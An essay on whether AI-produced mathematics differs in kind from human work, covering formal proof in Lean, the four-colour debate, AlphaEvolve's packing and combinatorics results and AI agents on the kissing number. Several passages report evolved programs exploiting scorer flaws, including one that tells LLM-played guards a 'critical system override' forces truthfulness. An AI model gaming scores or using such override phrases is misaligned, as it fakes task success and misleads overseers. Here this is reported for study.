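# Machine Proofs and Human Insight: Does AI Mathematics Differ in Kind?

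## Proof, discovery and understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians look for objects with stated properties, prove general statements about them, and try to see why those statements hold. Computers have helped with the first two tasks for half a century. Since about 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) systems, most of them large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it), have gone much further and written proofs of open research problems. Within days of OpenAI releasing a large set of such proofs, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* and reported that mathematicians' reactions ranged from excitement to frustration. Much of the argument now is about whether AI systems are producing the same sort of mathematics people have always made, or something that looks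 like it but lacks the part mathematicians value most.

### One theorem, two proofs

Take the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and add them up from the start. The running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, all of them perfect squares. The theorem is that this never fails. For every whole number n from 1 upwards,

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n².

Suppose somebody only wants a run of odd numbers, starting from 1, that adds up to 2025. The odd numbers from 1 to 89 work. Anyone can confirm this by adding the 45 numbers, whether the finder used a theorem, a computer search or luck. An explicit object like this, which shows that something is possible, is called a *construction*. Constructions are often easy to check, but showing that something is impossible, or that a pattern holds for infinitely many cases, requires a proof.

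Here is one proof of the theorem. Each term exceeds the last by 2, so by a standard result of algebra, the sum of the first n terms is given by a quadratic formula, An² + Bn + C. Two quadratic formulas that agree for three values of n agree for all of them. For n = 1, 2 and 3 the sums are 1, 4 and 9, which match n², so the sum is n² for every n. The proof is complete, but a reader can accept each step and still have no idea why the sums are squares.

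The other proof starts with a single dot. Adding three dots around it in an L-shape makes a two-by-two square, and adding five more makes a three-by-three square. Enlarging a square from n − 1 dots a side to n dots a side takes n dots along one edge and n along the other, less one for the corner they share, which comes to 2n − 1, the nth odd number. The picture therefore shows why the first n odd numbers add up to a square. The same approach works for other problems too. For example, the layers of a cube built this way contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, and their running totals are the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64. Nothing in the three-case check suggests where to look for such a sequence.

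The two are equally good as proofs of the statement. Philosophers often call the second kind explanatory, but Avigad (2026) points out in *Mathematical Understanding* that mathematicians also praise proofs for simplicity, generality, depth or insight, and that these qualities can add to understanding too.

### What a proof checker checks

The three-case proof relied on "a standard result of algebra". Published proofs routinely omit steps that an expert reader can fill in, but a *formal proof* includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. *Formalisation* means turning an ordinary written proof into a formal one. His list of formalised theorems includes Fermat's Last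 Theorem and the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, which Hales had earlier proved himself.

Most recent formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians choose Lean largely because of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives the library as his main reason for using Lean. According to lecture notes from MIT, Mathlib contains more than 266,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions.

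The slides *Lean*, on de Moura's site, illustrate the principle with a one-line example. A number n is odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. To prove in Lean that 3 is odd, the user supplies a k. Lean accepts 1, since 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, but rejects 2. For harder theorems, people and automatic tools assemble a long proof from many such steps and pass it to the *kernel*, a small program that checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. Users have to trust only the kernel. The MIT notes class everything else, including code from a language model, as "untrusted search". This division of labour suits AI well, because the kernel applies the same check to a proof that a model reached by guesswork as to one that an expert spent years on.

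Kernels are software too, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that developers responded by writing more independent checkers, 36 by Breitner's count. He wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness, and mathematicians then used this checker on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, someone trustworthy first writes down the statement alone. A tool then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions and only permitted axioms. Finally, several separately written kernels check the proof. The manual recommends this procedure for any proof that might be "malicious", including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

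Even then, Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If an author carelessly defines "odd" as "equal to 2k for some k", the kernel will accept a proof that 4 is odd. Somebody has to check the meaning by reading the statement and the definitions it relies on. The formal proof may also be sound but prove a different theorem from the one claimed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that readers need to run some tests before they take AI-generated Lean code as proof of a paper's claim. According to a passage from the post quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), OpenAI attached Lean code to 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. In one of those papers, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the attached code proves only a corollary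 from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorem.

Lean also doesn't check whether anyone can follow the argument. Its kernel can verify a proof without any explanation of why the inferences come in one order rather than another. Most people want that explanation as well as assurance that each inference is correct, as Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 in a passage that Avigad quotes.

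Formalising a proof can still produce understanding. Georges Gonthier formalised the four-colour theorem in 2005 using Coq, a proof assistant that predates Lean, and reports in *Formal Proof* that having to spell out every step led him to "new and rather elegant nuggets of mathematics", among them a new way to define when a map lies flat in the plane. But the people who benefited were those who spelled out the steps, and when a language model writes the formal proof, perhaps nobody has done that work.

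### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem, which Gonthier formalised, had already started the first long argument about machine proof. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Francis Guthrie posed the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but nobody noticed that it was wrong for ten years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a correct proof in 1976 with the help of a computer.

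Their argument has the same outline as the three-case proof about odd numbers, but on a much larger scale. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. General reasoning shows that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a finite list. A calculation for each arrangement then shows that the map cannot contain it. This contradiction proves the theorem. Appel and Haken's list had more than a thousand entries. A streamlined version from the 1990s has 633, and Gonthier notes that 137 of them are of the largest size, for which the number of colourings to consider reaches about 20 million.

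No person can go through that by hand, and in 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed the meaning of the word "proof". *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his reasoning. Proofs traditionally convince, can be formalised, and are *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look them over and check them. The four-colour proof has the first two features, but nobody can survey it. Mathematicians rely on a machine at the crucial point, and they trust it because of experience with how such machines behave, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that this brings experiment into mathematics, and that the four-colour theorem is the first mathematical proposition that people know *a posteriori*, that is, through experience and not by reasoning alone.

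Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In Teller's view, a good mathematician's argument is still a proof in the ordinary sense when it is too complex for a reader to follow, and so is a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that calculation is partly empirical but denied that this was new, since people who calculate by hand also rely on experience. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the knowledge such a proof gives is partly empirical, and added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a human's. Secco and Pereira relate an anecdote of Appel's that supports Prawitz's point about trust. At an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one that took 700 pages of hand calculation.

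Tymoczko's case is now weaker on the reliability of the result, because Gonthier's formalisation removed the need to trust the original programs and left only a general-purpose checker to rely on. Secco and Pereira also find that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the whole at a glance. A machine can do all the step-by-step checking, and people may still lack any view of the whole.

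### Understanding as the aim

The geometer William Thurston thought that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was about understanding rather than reliability. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he attributed it to "a continuing desire for human understanding", because people wanted to follow the proof as well as to be sure of the result. He wrote that people new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want the printout. More generally, he claimed that mathematicians succeed to the extent that their work lets people think more clearly and effectively about mathematics, and that theorems are a means to that end.

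Thurston supported the claim with his own career. As a young man he proved a string of dramatic results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston did not think he had exhausted the subject. He blamed his papers, which recorded his conclusions without the background needed to follow them, and a system of credit that left newcomers little to gain. He had given people answers when they wanted "personal understanding". His experience is relevant to AI because it shows that correct and important theorems, even from a human author, can drive people out of a field when they arrive faster than people can absorb them.

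Readers often forget that Thurston wrote the essay to defend himself, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recalls. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised loosely proved mathematics and used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. In their reply, *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they warned that "a mathematician of extraordinary power" should be careful about generalising from what works for him. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, compare his essay with the testimony of equally distinguished mathematicians whose use of computers suggests a very different picture of the subject. Hales, unlike Thurston, emphasises mathematics' consistency and its "unparalleled reliability". Weatherall and Wolfson hold a position far from Hales's, arguing in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal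 correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be worth having. Thurston's view is widely quoted, but it is one of several.

It also leaves "understanding" undefined. Avigad tries to fill the gap by looking at how people use the word. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve, the reasoning they can carry out and the theorems they can apply. Understanding the concept of a group (a basic structure in algebra) means being able to state the definition, recognise examples, tell different types apart and use the theorems. Similarly, historians say that Bernhard Riemann deepened the understanding of primes through his work on the zeta function, a formula that ties the prime numbers to the calculus of complex numbers. They mean that his work enabled two later mathematicians to prove the prime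 number theorem in 1896.

Avigad concludes that understanding a piece of mathematics means having a loosely defined set of abilities that varies with context. Understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step and to discover that proof and others like it. He also proposes that a theory of understanding can describe these abilities without specifying how a brain, a neural network or a research community carries them out, so the same theory could apply to machines.

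Avigad says that his account is closer to those that look for the representations behind performance, though it is easy to mistake for the view that only outward performance counts. He treats large abilities as made up of smaller ones, just as long addition consists of adding single digits and keeping track of columns. It would therefore matter to him if a system could produce a proof but lacked the smaller abilities that normally go into producing one.

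### From open problem to standard theory

If understanding is spread over a community, it takes time to form, and a finished proof comes early in that process. The mathematician Terence Tao described the whole process in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, published as *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He asks the reader to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and then asks what mathematicians wanted from solving problems.

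Tao starts with the simplest goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time it falls short. *Generation* alone produces many wrong proofs, so the goal must include *verification*. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. An online database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert has vouched for the argument in a substantial number of them. Tao therefore adds *exposition* to the goal. He finds current AI writing almost flawless in grammar but poor in judgement, with pages on trivial steps and a few lines on the new idea. He also worries that it is too polished. A human author's struggles leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation, that help the reader see where to slow down.

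The next stage after exposition is *digestion*, in which other mathematicians come to understand, accept and use a result. Authors can help by recounting their false starts. AI tools do this badly because it is hard to see how they reached an answer. The last and slowest stage is *canonicalisation*, in which mathematicians find the result's natural level of generality and "its right proof rather than its first proof", and the result enters the textbooks. For the odd numbers, the square of dots belongs in the textbook, whichever proof came first. Tao considers canonicalisation the most valuable stage and the hardest to automate, and he notes that AI systems learned their mathematics from its output.

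He fears that proofs will pile up faster than anyone can check, explain or absorb them. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. This is a rule about what the community should accept, and it would apply however well the machine understood the proof. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, reaches a similar worry through an older thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could instantly tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. Rav thought they would still need proofs, because proofs contain the methods and connections that lead to further work. Enayat remarks that the oracle now looks modest, since AI supplies the proofs as well. People can find out whether those proofs contain such methods and connections only by trying to use them.

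### Product, process and grasp

"Different in kind" can mean that the mathematics itself is different, that it is reached in a different way, or that the system does not understand what it has found. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Teller's reply to Tymoczko separates the first two by arguing that a strange way of producing or checking a proof need not make the proof itself strange.

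In each case the difference could also be one of degree, which would shrink if, for example, experts had more time to study a proof or the system had more training. A difference in kind would remain despite such changes, because one side entirely lacks something the other has.

Evidence about the *product* comes from whether experts can restate machine constructions and proofs in familiar terms, shorten them, and take from them a method that works elsewhere. If experts can do this but need longer than usual, machine mathematics is only harder to understand. It would differ in kind if every such attempt failed, or if the proofs depended on ideas no person can learn. Machine proofs should be compared with human first drafts. Avigad mentions that Richard Dedekind published four versions of one proof in the nineteenth century, so an ugly first proof from a machine is weak evidence of a difference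 in kind.

The useful evidence about the *process* is a record of how many attempts the system made, what it discarded, how much it took from the literature and how far people steered it. Tao complains that companies often don't disclose these facts, and that they announce successes but not failures. Human mathematicians also guess and fail, so making more guesses is a difference of degree. The case for a difference in kind would be stronger if the record showed blind search from start to finish, with no plan and no partial idea of why an approach might work.

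*Grasp* is the hardest to test, but Avigad's account at least gives testers something to look for. They can ask the system to explain the key step, find a planted error, say what happens when an assumption changes, or prove a neighbouring result. If it does all of this but less reliably than an expert, it differs from the expert in degree. Proving a hard theorem and then failing on an easy variant that anyone who had found the proof could handle would be a pattern not seen in people, and would count towards a difference in kind. Some people hold that understanding also requires awareness, and for them good results on every test would leave the question open.

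## Packing records found by evolving programs

Packing problems involve fitting copies of a shape into a given space as tightly as possible. They suit computers well because anyone can check a better arrangement once it is found. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced several packing records set by its system AlphaEvolve. The system uses *evolutionary program search*, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic score determines which are kept. Its developers and users have described its method and many of its failures, so the record of how it reached its results is unusually full.

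### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also writes a *scorer*, a program that runs each candidate and rates the result. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
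2. It shows them to a language model, with their scores and any advice from the user, and asks for an improvement.
3. The model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to remove and the code to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program, and the scorer rates it.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents. The database also keeps a variety of weaker ones so the search does not get stuck on small variations of one idea. Two versions of Google's Gemini model write the edits. A fast one supplies most of the suggestions, and a slower one occasionally supplies better ones. People evolved programs long before language models existed, but they had to write the rules for changing the code by hand. A language model can make changes that draw on what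 it has learned about programming and mathematics.

AlphaEvolve builds on FunSearch, a 2023 DeepMind system that found new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve also usually needs only thousands of suggestions from a model, where FunSearch needed millions from a small one.

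### Programs that write and programs that search

A program can construct a packing directly, for example by placing circles in rows at fixed distances. This works well when the best packing is highly symmetric, because symmetric objects tend to have short descriptions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) give another reason it works in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Most problems have many mediocre solutions that no small change can improve, and an ordinary search easily gets stuck at one. Few of these solutions have short programs, so a search among short programs tends to avoid them.

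Many of the best packings are irregular, though, and a language model is slow. If each call to the model yields only one arrangement, the computer that scores the arrangements is idle most of the time. AlphaEvolve therefore usually evolves programs that *search* for an arrangement. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, starting from the best arrangement so far, and is scored on the best arrangement it finds. One call to the model can lead to millions of attempts this way.

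The final record often comes from several such programs run in succession. Early ones make large changes to a poor arrangement, and later ones make fine adjustments to a good one. People often cannot interpret the search programs, but they can still study the resulting arrangement.

### Twelve hexagons in a hexagon

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found smaller regular hexagons that can hold 11 and 12 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 without overlaps. For 12 hexagons, it reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 4 to 3.942, which raises the covered share of its area from 75% to about 77%. Because area grows with the square of the side, the outer side must be at least √12, or about 3.46. For 11 hexagons, AlphaEvolve reduced the outer side from 3.943 to 3.931.

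The small hexagons sit at different angles, with uneven gaps between them. Johann Schellhorn, who later analysed and refined the packings, pointed out that AlphaEvolve had not made them completely symmetric. Georgiev and colleagues found this surprising and cite it as a warning that the system can miss ideas that seem obvious to people.

During the search, the scorer finds the smallest outer hexagon that contains all the small ones and adds a penalty for any overlap. The search can therefore pass through arrangements with overlaps, but the penalty is steep enough that it cannot end on one.

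Checking the result is separate from finding it, and much easier. Novikov and colleagues published their constructions with code to verify them. For the 12 hexagons, the check only has to confirm that all 72 corners lie inside the outer hexagon and that a straight line separates the two hexagons in each of the 66 pairs. This proves that the hexagons fit inside an outer hexagon of side 3.942, but not that a smaller one is impossible, which AlphaEvolve has no means of proving.

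Some record packings are correct and new but may not contain any idea that mathematicians can use elsewhere. Another problem, for example, is to pack 26 circles of any size into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635. Other people then improved the published arrangement in later decimal places, and a short new run of AlphaEvolve beat their results. Georgiev and colleagues say that further gains on this problem are "largely a function of computational investment".

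### Sixty-seven problems

In the broadest test of AlphaEvolve, Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind worked with Tao and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano on 67 problems, trying a new one every day or two for a few months. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. For some of the 36, mathematicians had already proved that no better result was possible.

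One improvement was a smaller cube that holds 11 unit cubes, with a side of about 2.895, down from the previous record of 2.912. Another raised the record number of spheres that can touch a central one in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593.

The study also describes its failures, which Tao has complained companies seldom report. AlphaEvolve looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture about polynomials and Sidorenko's about networks, and found none. This is little evidence for or against the conjectures, since a counterexample may not exist or may be hard to reach by gradual improvement.

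Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team got comparable results in a day or two each, often in fields where they were not experts. The paper says AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had made the effort to find, and it recommends other approaches for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights".

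Expert advice nearly doubled AlphaEvolve's result on one problem. The aim is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any step d, the running total of the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays within the range −2 to 2. Without hints, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. The team then suggested sequences in which the sign at position a × b is the product of the signs at a and b, at least approximately. With this advice, AlphaEvolve reached 380 in the same time, still far short of the longest possible sequence, which has 1,160 terms.

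In other cases, AlphaEvolve set a record only after the mathematicians gave it advice. Another team, using a different AI method, had tried for months without success to choose 112 points from a 64 by 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. AlphaEvolve found such a set in a few days, after the mathematicians told it that the set would probably be nearly symmetric, with most of its points close to the edges. On a problem about differences between whole numbers, it could not beat the record until they gave it code for a known construction.

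Telling AlphaEvolve that a better answer existed was sometimes enough to improve its results. When asked for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, it first produced sets much larger than the smallest known. The team then told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, and the results improved immediately and eventually matched that size.

These records are therefore the joint work of people and AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert on the problem, and that the two together generally got the best results.

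### Programs that exploit the scorer

Selection keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake in the scorer. One of the 67 problems is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain if it has a given share of all possible connections. Alexander Razborov had already proved the exact answer, which forms a curve, and the team wanted to see if AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. Each program produced 100 networks. The scorer plotted each network as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and gave better scores for a smaller area under the lines.

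The area soon became smaller than Razborov's theorem allows. The true curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below it, through combinations that no network can have. The programs had placed their points so that the lines cut off as much of this forbidden area as possible. The team replaced the straight lines with others that provably never pass below the curve, and the programs then converged on Razborov's answer.

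A mathematician who got a better value than a proven optimum would look for the mistake, though the comparison is a little unfair here because the team had hidden from AlphaEvolve which problem it was working on. Similar things happened on other problems, including the first one the team tried. There, programs proposed highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting inaccuracies in the scorer's approximate method of computing areas.

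In a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110, the programs had to question guards who might lie, and cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve quickly found a perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. AlphaEvolve's notes correctly identified this problem. Later programs earned the full $110 by telling the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth. The notes show some grasp of why the score was low, which blind trial and error would not produce. The override also shows how easily a program can score highly without solving the intended problem.

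### From one size to every size

A packing record for 12 hexagons doesn't show how to pack 13. Georgiev and colleagues therefore also asked for programs that work for every size n, and scored each one on many values of n. They got better results when they showed the model good solutions only for small n. More examples seemed to make it less likely to find a simple rule.

One test was to stack n identical blocks so that the top one sticks out as far as possible over the edge of a table. The best overhang is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, measured in block lengths, so five blocks can reach about 1.14. AlphaEvolve produced the correct rule after one or two rounds. The model's notes derive the positions from the principle that each block should go as far out as balance allows. But the puzzle is a classic, and the model may have recognised it even though the prompt didn't name it.

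A newer problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid except for exactly one square in each row and each column. An easy method uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for the competition's 2025 × 2025 grid. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which gives 2,112 for that grid. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for perfect squares, the only sizes on which the team scored it. Some programs produced the pattern directly, while others worked without encoding the principle behind it. The team also plotted one program's results for all n, and its performance was uneven at sizes other than perfect squares. Someone who understood why the pattern was optimal would have a better chance of adapting it to those sizes, but the scoring had not rewarded programs for doing so.

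For a problem about *Kakeya sets*, the team also obtained a machine proof that covers infinitely many sizes. The problem uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a prime p, so that p counts as 0. Points in three-dimensional space have whole-number coordinates from 0 to p − 1, so there are p³ of them. A Kakeya set is a collection of these points that contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be.

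AlphaEvolve's programs had to build Kakeya sets for many large primes p, and the scorer averaged the sets' sizes, adjusted for p. One program gave sets of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points when p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 13, that is at most 697 of the 2,197 points. The team passed the program to Deep Think, a version of Gemini designed for long reasoning, which worked out the formula and wrote a proof. The team compared the formula with counts for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then turned the argument into a formal proof in Lean.

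The improvement was small, since earlier mathematicians already had the first two terms of the formula. In four dimensions, the process also needed more human help. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a deep topic in number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They noticed that AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one except in one three-dimensional slice. Nobody had given the system that publication, though it may have been in the language model's training data.

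For a related type of set, called a Nikodym set, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse with Deep Think. The mathematicians started from this construction, replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, and added a probabilistic argument. Their version was better than AlphaEvolve's and beat the best known construction. Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

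### Optimisation and insight

Some of the records fit the description of optimisation without insight, in which the system tries many things and keeps what scores well, and nobody learns why it works. In one problem, the goal is to find a function that, when combined with itself in a certain way, comes as close as possible to a flat block. AlphaEvolve's best answer is a function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that it is difficult to plot.

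Another problem is to find sets of whole numbers with few distinct sums but many distinct differences. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 1.1446 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. People then raised it to 1.1731 using theoretical methods closer to the original human construction.

Other cases are harder to describe as blind search. The best function for one classical inequality is the bell curve, which AlphaEvolve proposed within two rounds. A conventional optimiser would have returned a long table of numbers close to the curve, without the formula. The model was probably reproducing a textbook fact, but that still means the search started from relevant mathematics.

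AlphaEvolve also exposed a mistake by the mathematicians. They thought they knew exactly when a certain inequality about polynomials holds, and used AlphaEvolve to look for examples that would confirm this. The examples suggested that the inequality holds slightly more often. When the team examined them, they saw what they had overlooked. The roots of each polynomial had to add up to zero, but one of their extreme cases needed real roots that all had the same absolute value, which is impossible for an odd number of roots unless they are all zero. The mathematicians found this elementary explanation themselves, but they would not have looked for it without AlphaEvolve's examples.

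### Results from 2026

Later work has questioned how much the evolution matters. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine problems. One samples many programs independently from a language model, and the other generates them in sequence, taking earlier attempts into account. The sequential method did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and the independent one did so on four. The sequential method also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably on a much smaller budget.

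Novikov and colleagues had found that AlphaEvolve did clearly worse without evolution, but they tested it on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, so both findings may be right. On some problems, a capable model, a good scorer and plenty of attempts seem to be enough.

Mathematicians now also use AlphaEvolve for everyday experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists new bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. It also quotes Tao, who says that quickly testing a proposed inequality for counterexamples improves mathematicians' intuition and makes it easier to find rigorous proofs.

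The strongest evidence against "optimisation without insight" comes from five mathematicians who were studying ways to shuffle a deck of cards. Certain swaps lead from one order of the cards to another, always upward. A *Bruhat interval* consists of all the orders between a start and an end, including both. With three cards, for example, the interval from 213 to 321 contains 213, 231, 312 and 321, which form a square. For larger decks the intervals become extremely complicated. The mathematicians wanted intervals with a high d-invariant, roughly a measure of this complexity, and Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight.

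Quanta Magazine reports that the resulting program was about 50 lines long. While trying to understand it, Jordan Ellenberg realised that it could be shortened to about five lines if the number of cards was a power of 2. The intervals it produced turned out to be hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of squares and cubes, which nobody had asked for. Geordie Williamson said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

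AlphaEvolve had tested the pattern only for particular deck sizes. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) proved in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* that it works in general. For n cards, where n is a power of 2, the hypercube's dimension is of order n log n, and no hypercube in such an interval can have a dimension larger by more than a constant factor. They also showed that its corners are exactly the permutations with a simple property that researchers already knew from numerical integration and mathematical finance.

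This result largely meets Tao's standard for digestion, because people could read the program, simplify it, prove why it worked and connect it to other mathematics. It is weaker evidence that AlphaEvolve understood what it had found, since the system was searching for something else and the mathematicians recognised the hypercube. Still, the notes the model wrote along the way impressed Nicolás Libedinsky, who said that a human who thought like that would be "extremely creative".

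Mathematicians are still working out when such intervals are hypercubes. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) shows that an interval is a hypercube if it has a "magic word", a special sequence of basic swaps. Each order in the interval then corresponds to a different choice of which optional swaps to keep, and these choices match the corners of a hypercube. The paper conjectures that every hypercube interval has a magic word, and confirms this for decks of up to six cards.

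## The kissing number: symmetry, search and explanation

AlphaEvolve's records cover dozens of unrelated problems. The kissing number problem allows a closer comparison, because people and several AI systems have competed for the same records. The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in a given number of dimensions. According to a possibly apocryphal story, Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory disagreed in 1694 about whether the number in three dimensions was twelve or thirteen. Newton said twelve, and mathematicians proved him right in 1952, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’* recounts.

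### Points at least 60 degrees apart

If every sphere has radius 1, two outer spheres overlap unless their centres are at least 2 apart. When the distance is exactly 2, their centres and the centre of the central sphere form an equilateral triangle, so the points where the two spheres touch the central one are 60 degrees apart. The problem is therefore to place as many points as possible on a sphere with every pair at least 60 degrees apart.

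Mathematicians usually state this condition with the *inner product*. The inner product of two points is the number you get by multiplying their first coordinates, their second coordinates and so on, then adding the results. For points at distance 1 from the origin, it equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine of 60 degrees is 1/2, so every pair must have an inner product of at most 1/2.

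In the plane, the points (1, 0) and (1/2, √3/2) are 60 degrees apart, and their inner product is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × √3/2 = 1/2. Continuing around the circle in steps of 60 degrees gives six points. Seven points would divide the circle into seven gaps, at least one of them smaller than 52 degrees, so the kissing number in the plane is six.

No argument this simple works in higher dimensions, because points on a sphere don't follow one another in a single order. Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. Elsewhere they look for larger arrangements, each of which proves a lower bound. To verify an arrangement of 604 points, for example, a computer has to check 182,106 pairs.

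### Dimension 11: from 592 to 604

For about 40 years, the best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 582 points. Mikhail Ganzhinov of Aalto University raised this to 592 in a 2022 preprint. In *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a 2025 news item from the Finnish computing institute HIIT, he explains that he made the problem smaller by considering only arrangements with "a high degree of symmetry".

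The six points in the plane show why requiring symmetry helps. Turning the plane by 60 degrees carries each point to the next, so one point and one rotation determine the whole arrangement. A search restricted to highly symmetric arrangements has to choose only a few points, and the symmetries determine the rest. Ganzhinov also set records of 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14. The symmetries explain where the points in such an arrangement come from, but this kind of search cannot find a better arrangement that lacks them.

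AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in May 2025. Georgiev and colleagues had it search for a fixed number of vectors, using a score that was perfect only if none of the corresponding spheres overlapped. The score did not reward patterns. The inner products prove that all 593 spheres fit, but they don't explain why there is room for one more than in Ganzhinov's arrangement.

Ganzhinov predicted in October 2025 that the record could go "well beyond 600". His thesis adviser, Patric Östergård, thought Ganzhinov might win it back himself. Instead, AI agents (language models that can run code and carry out long tasks) passed 600 by May 2026. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, the platform the agents used. Agents from different developers work on the same open problems, and all can see the scorer's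 code, the best solutions so far and a discussion board.

The first target was 594 points. The agents began with arrangements in which some spheres overlapped, and tried to reduce the total overlap. For a while, several made small improvements to one arrangement with an overlap of about 0.156. Then an agent named alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119, which others refined. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the score with a smoother formula and reduced the overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰.

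Even an overlap that small disqualifies an arrangement. But most of the inner products were now very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1, on a scale where the limit is 2. The agent rounded them to exact values, which gave a valid arrangement of 594 points.

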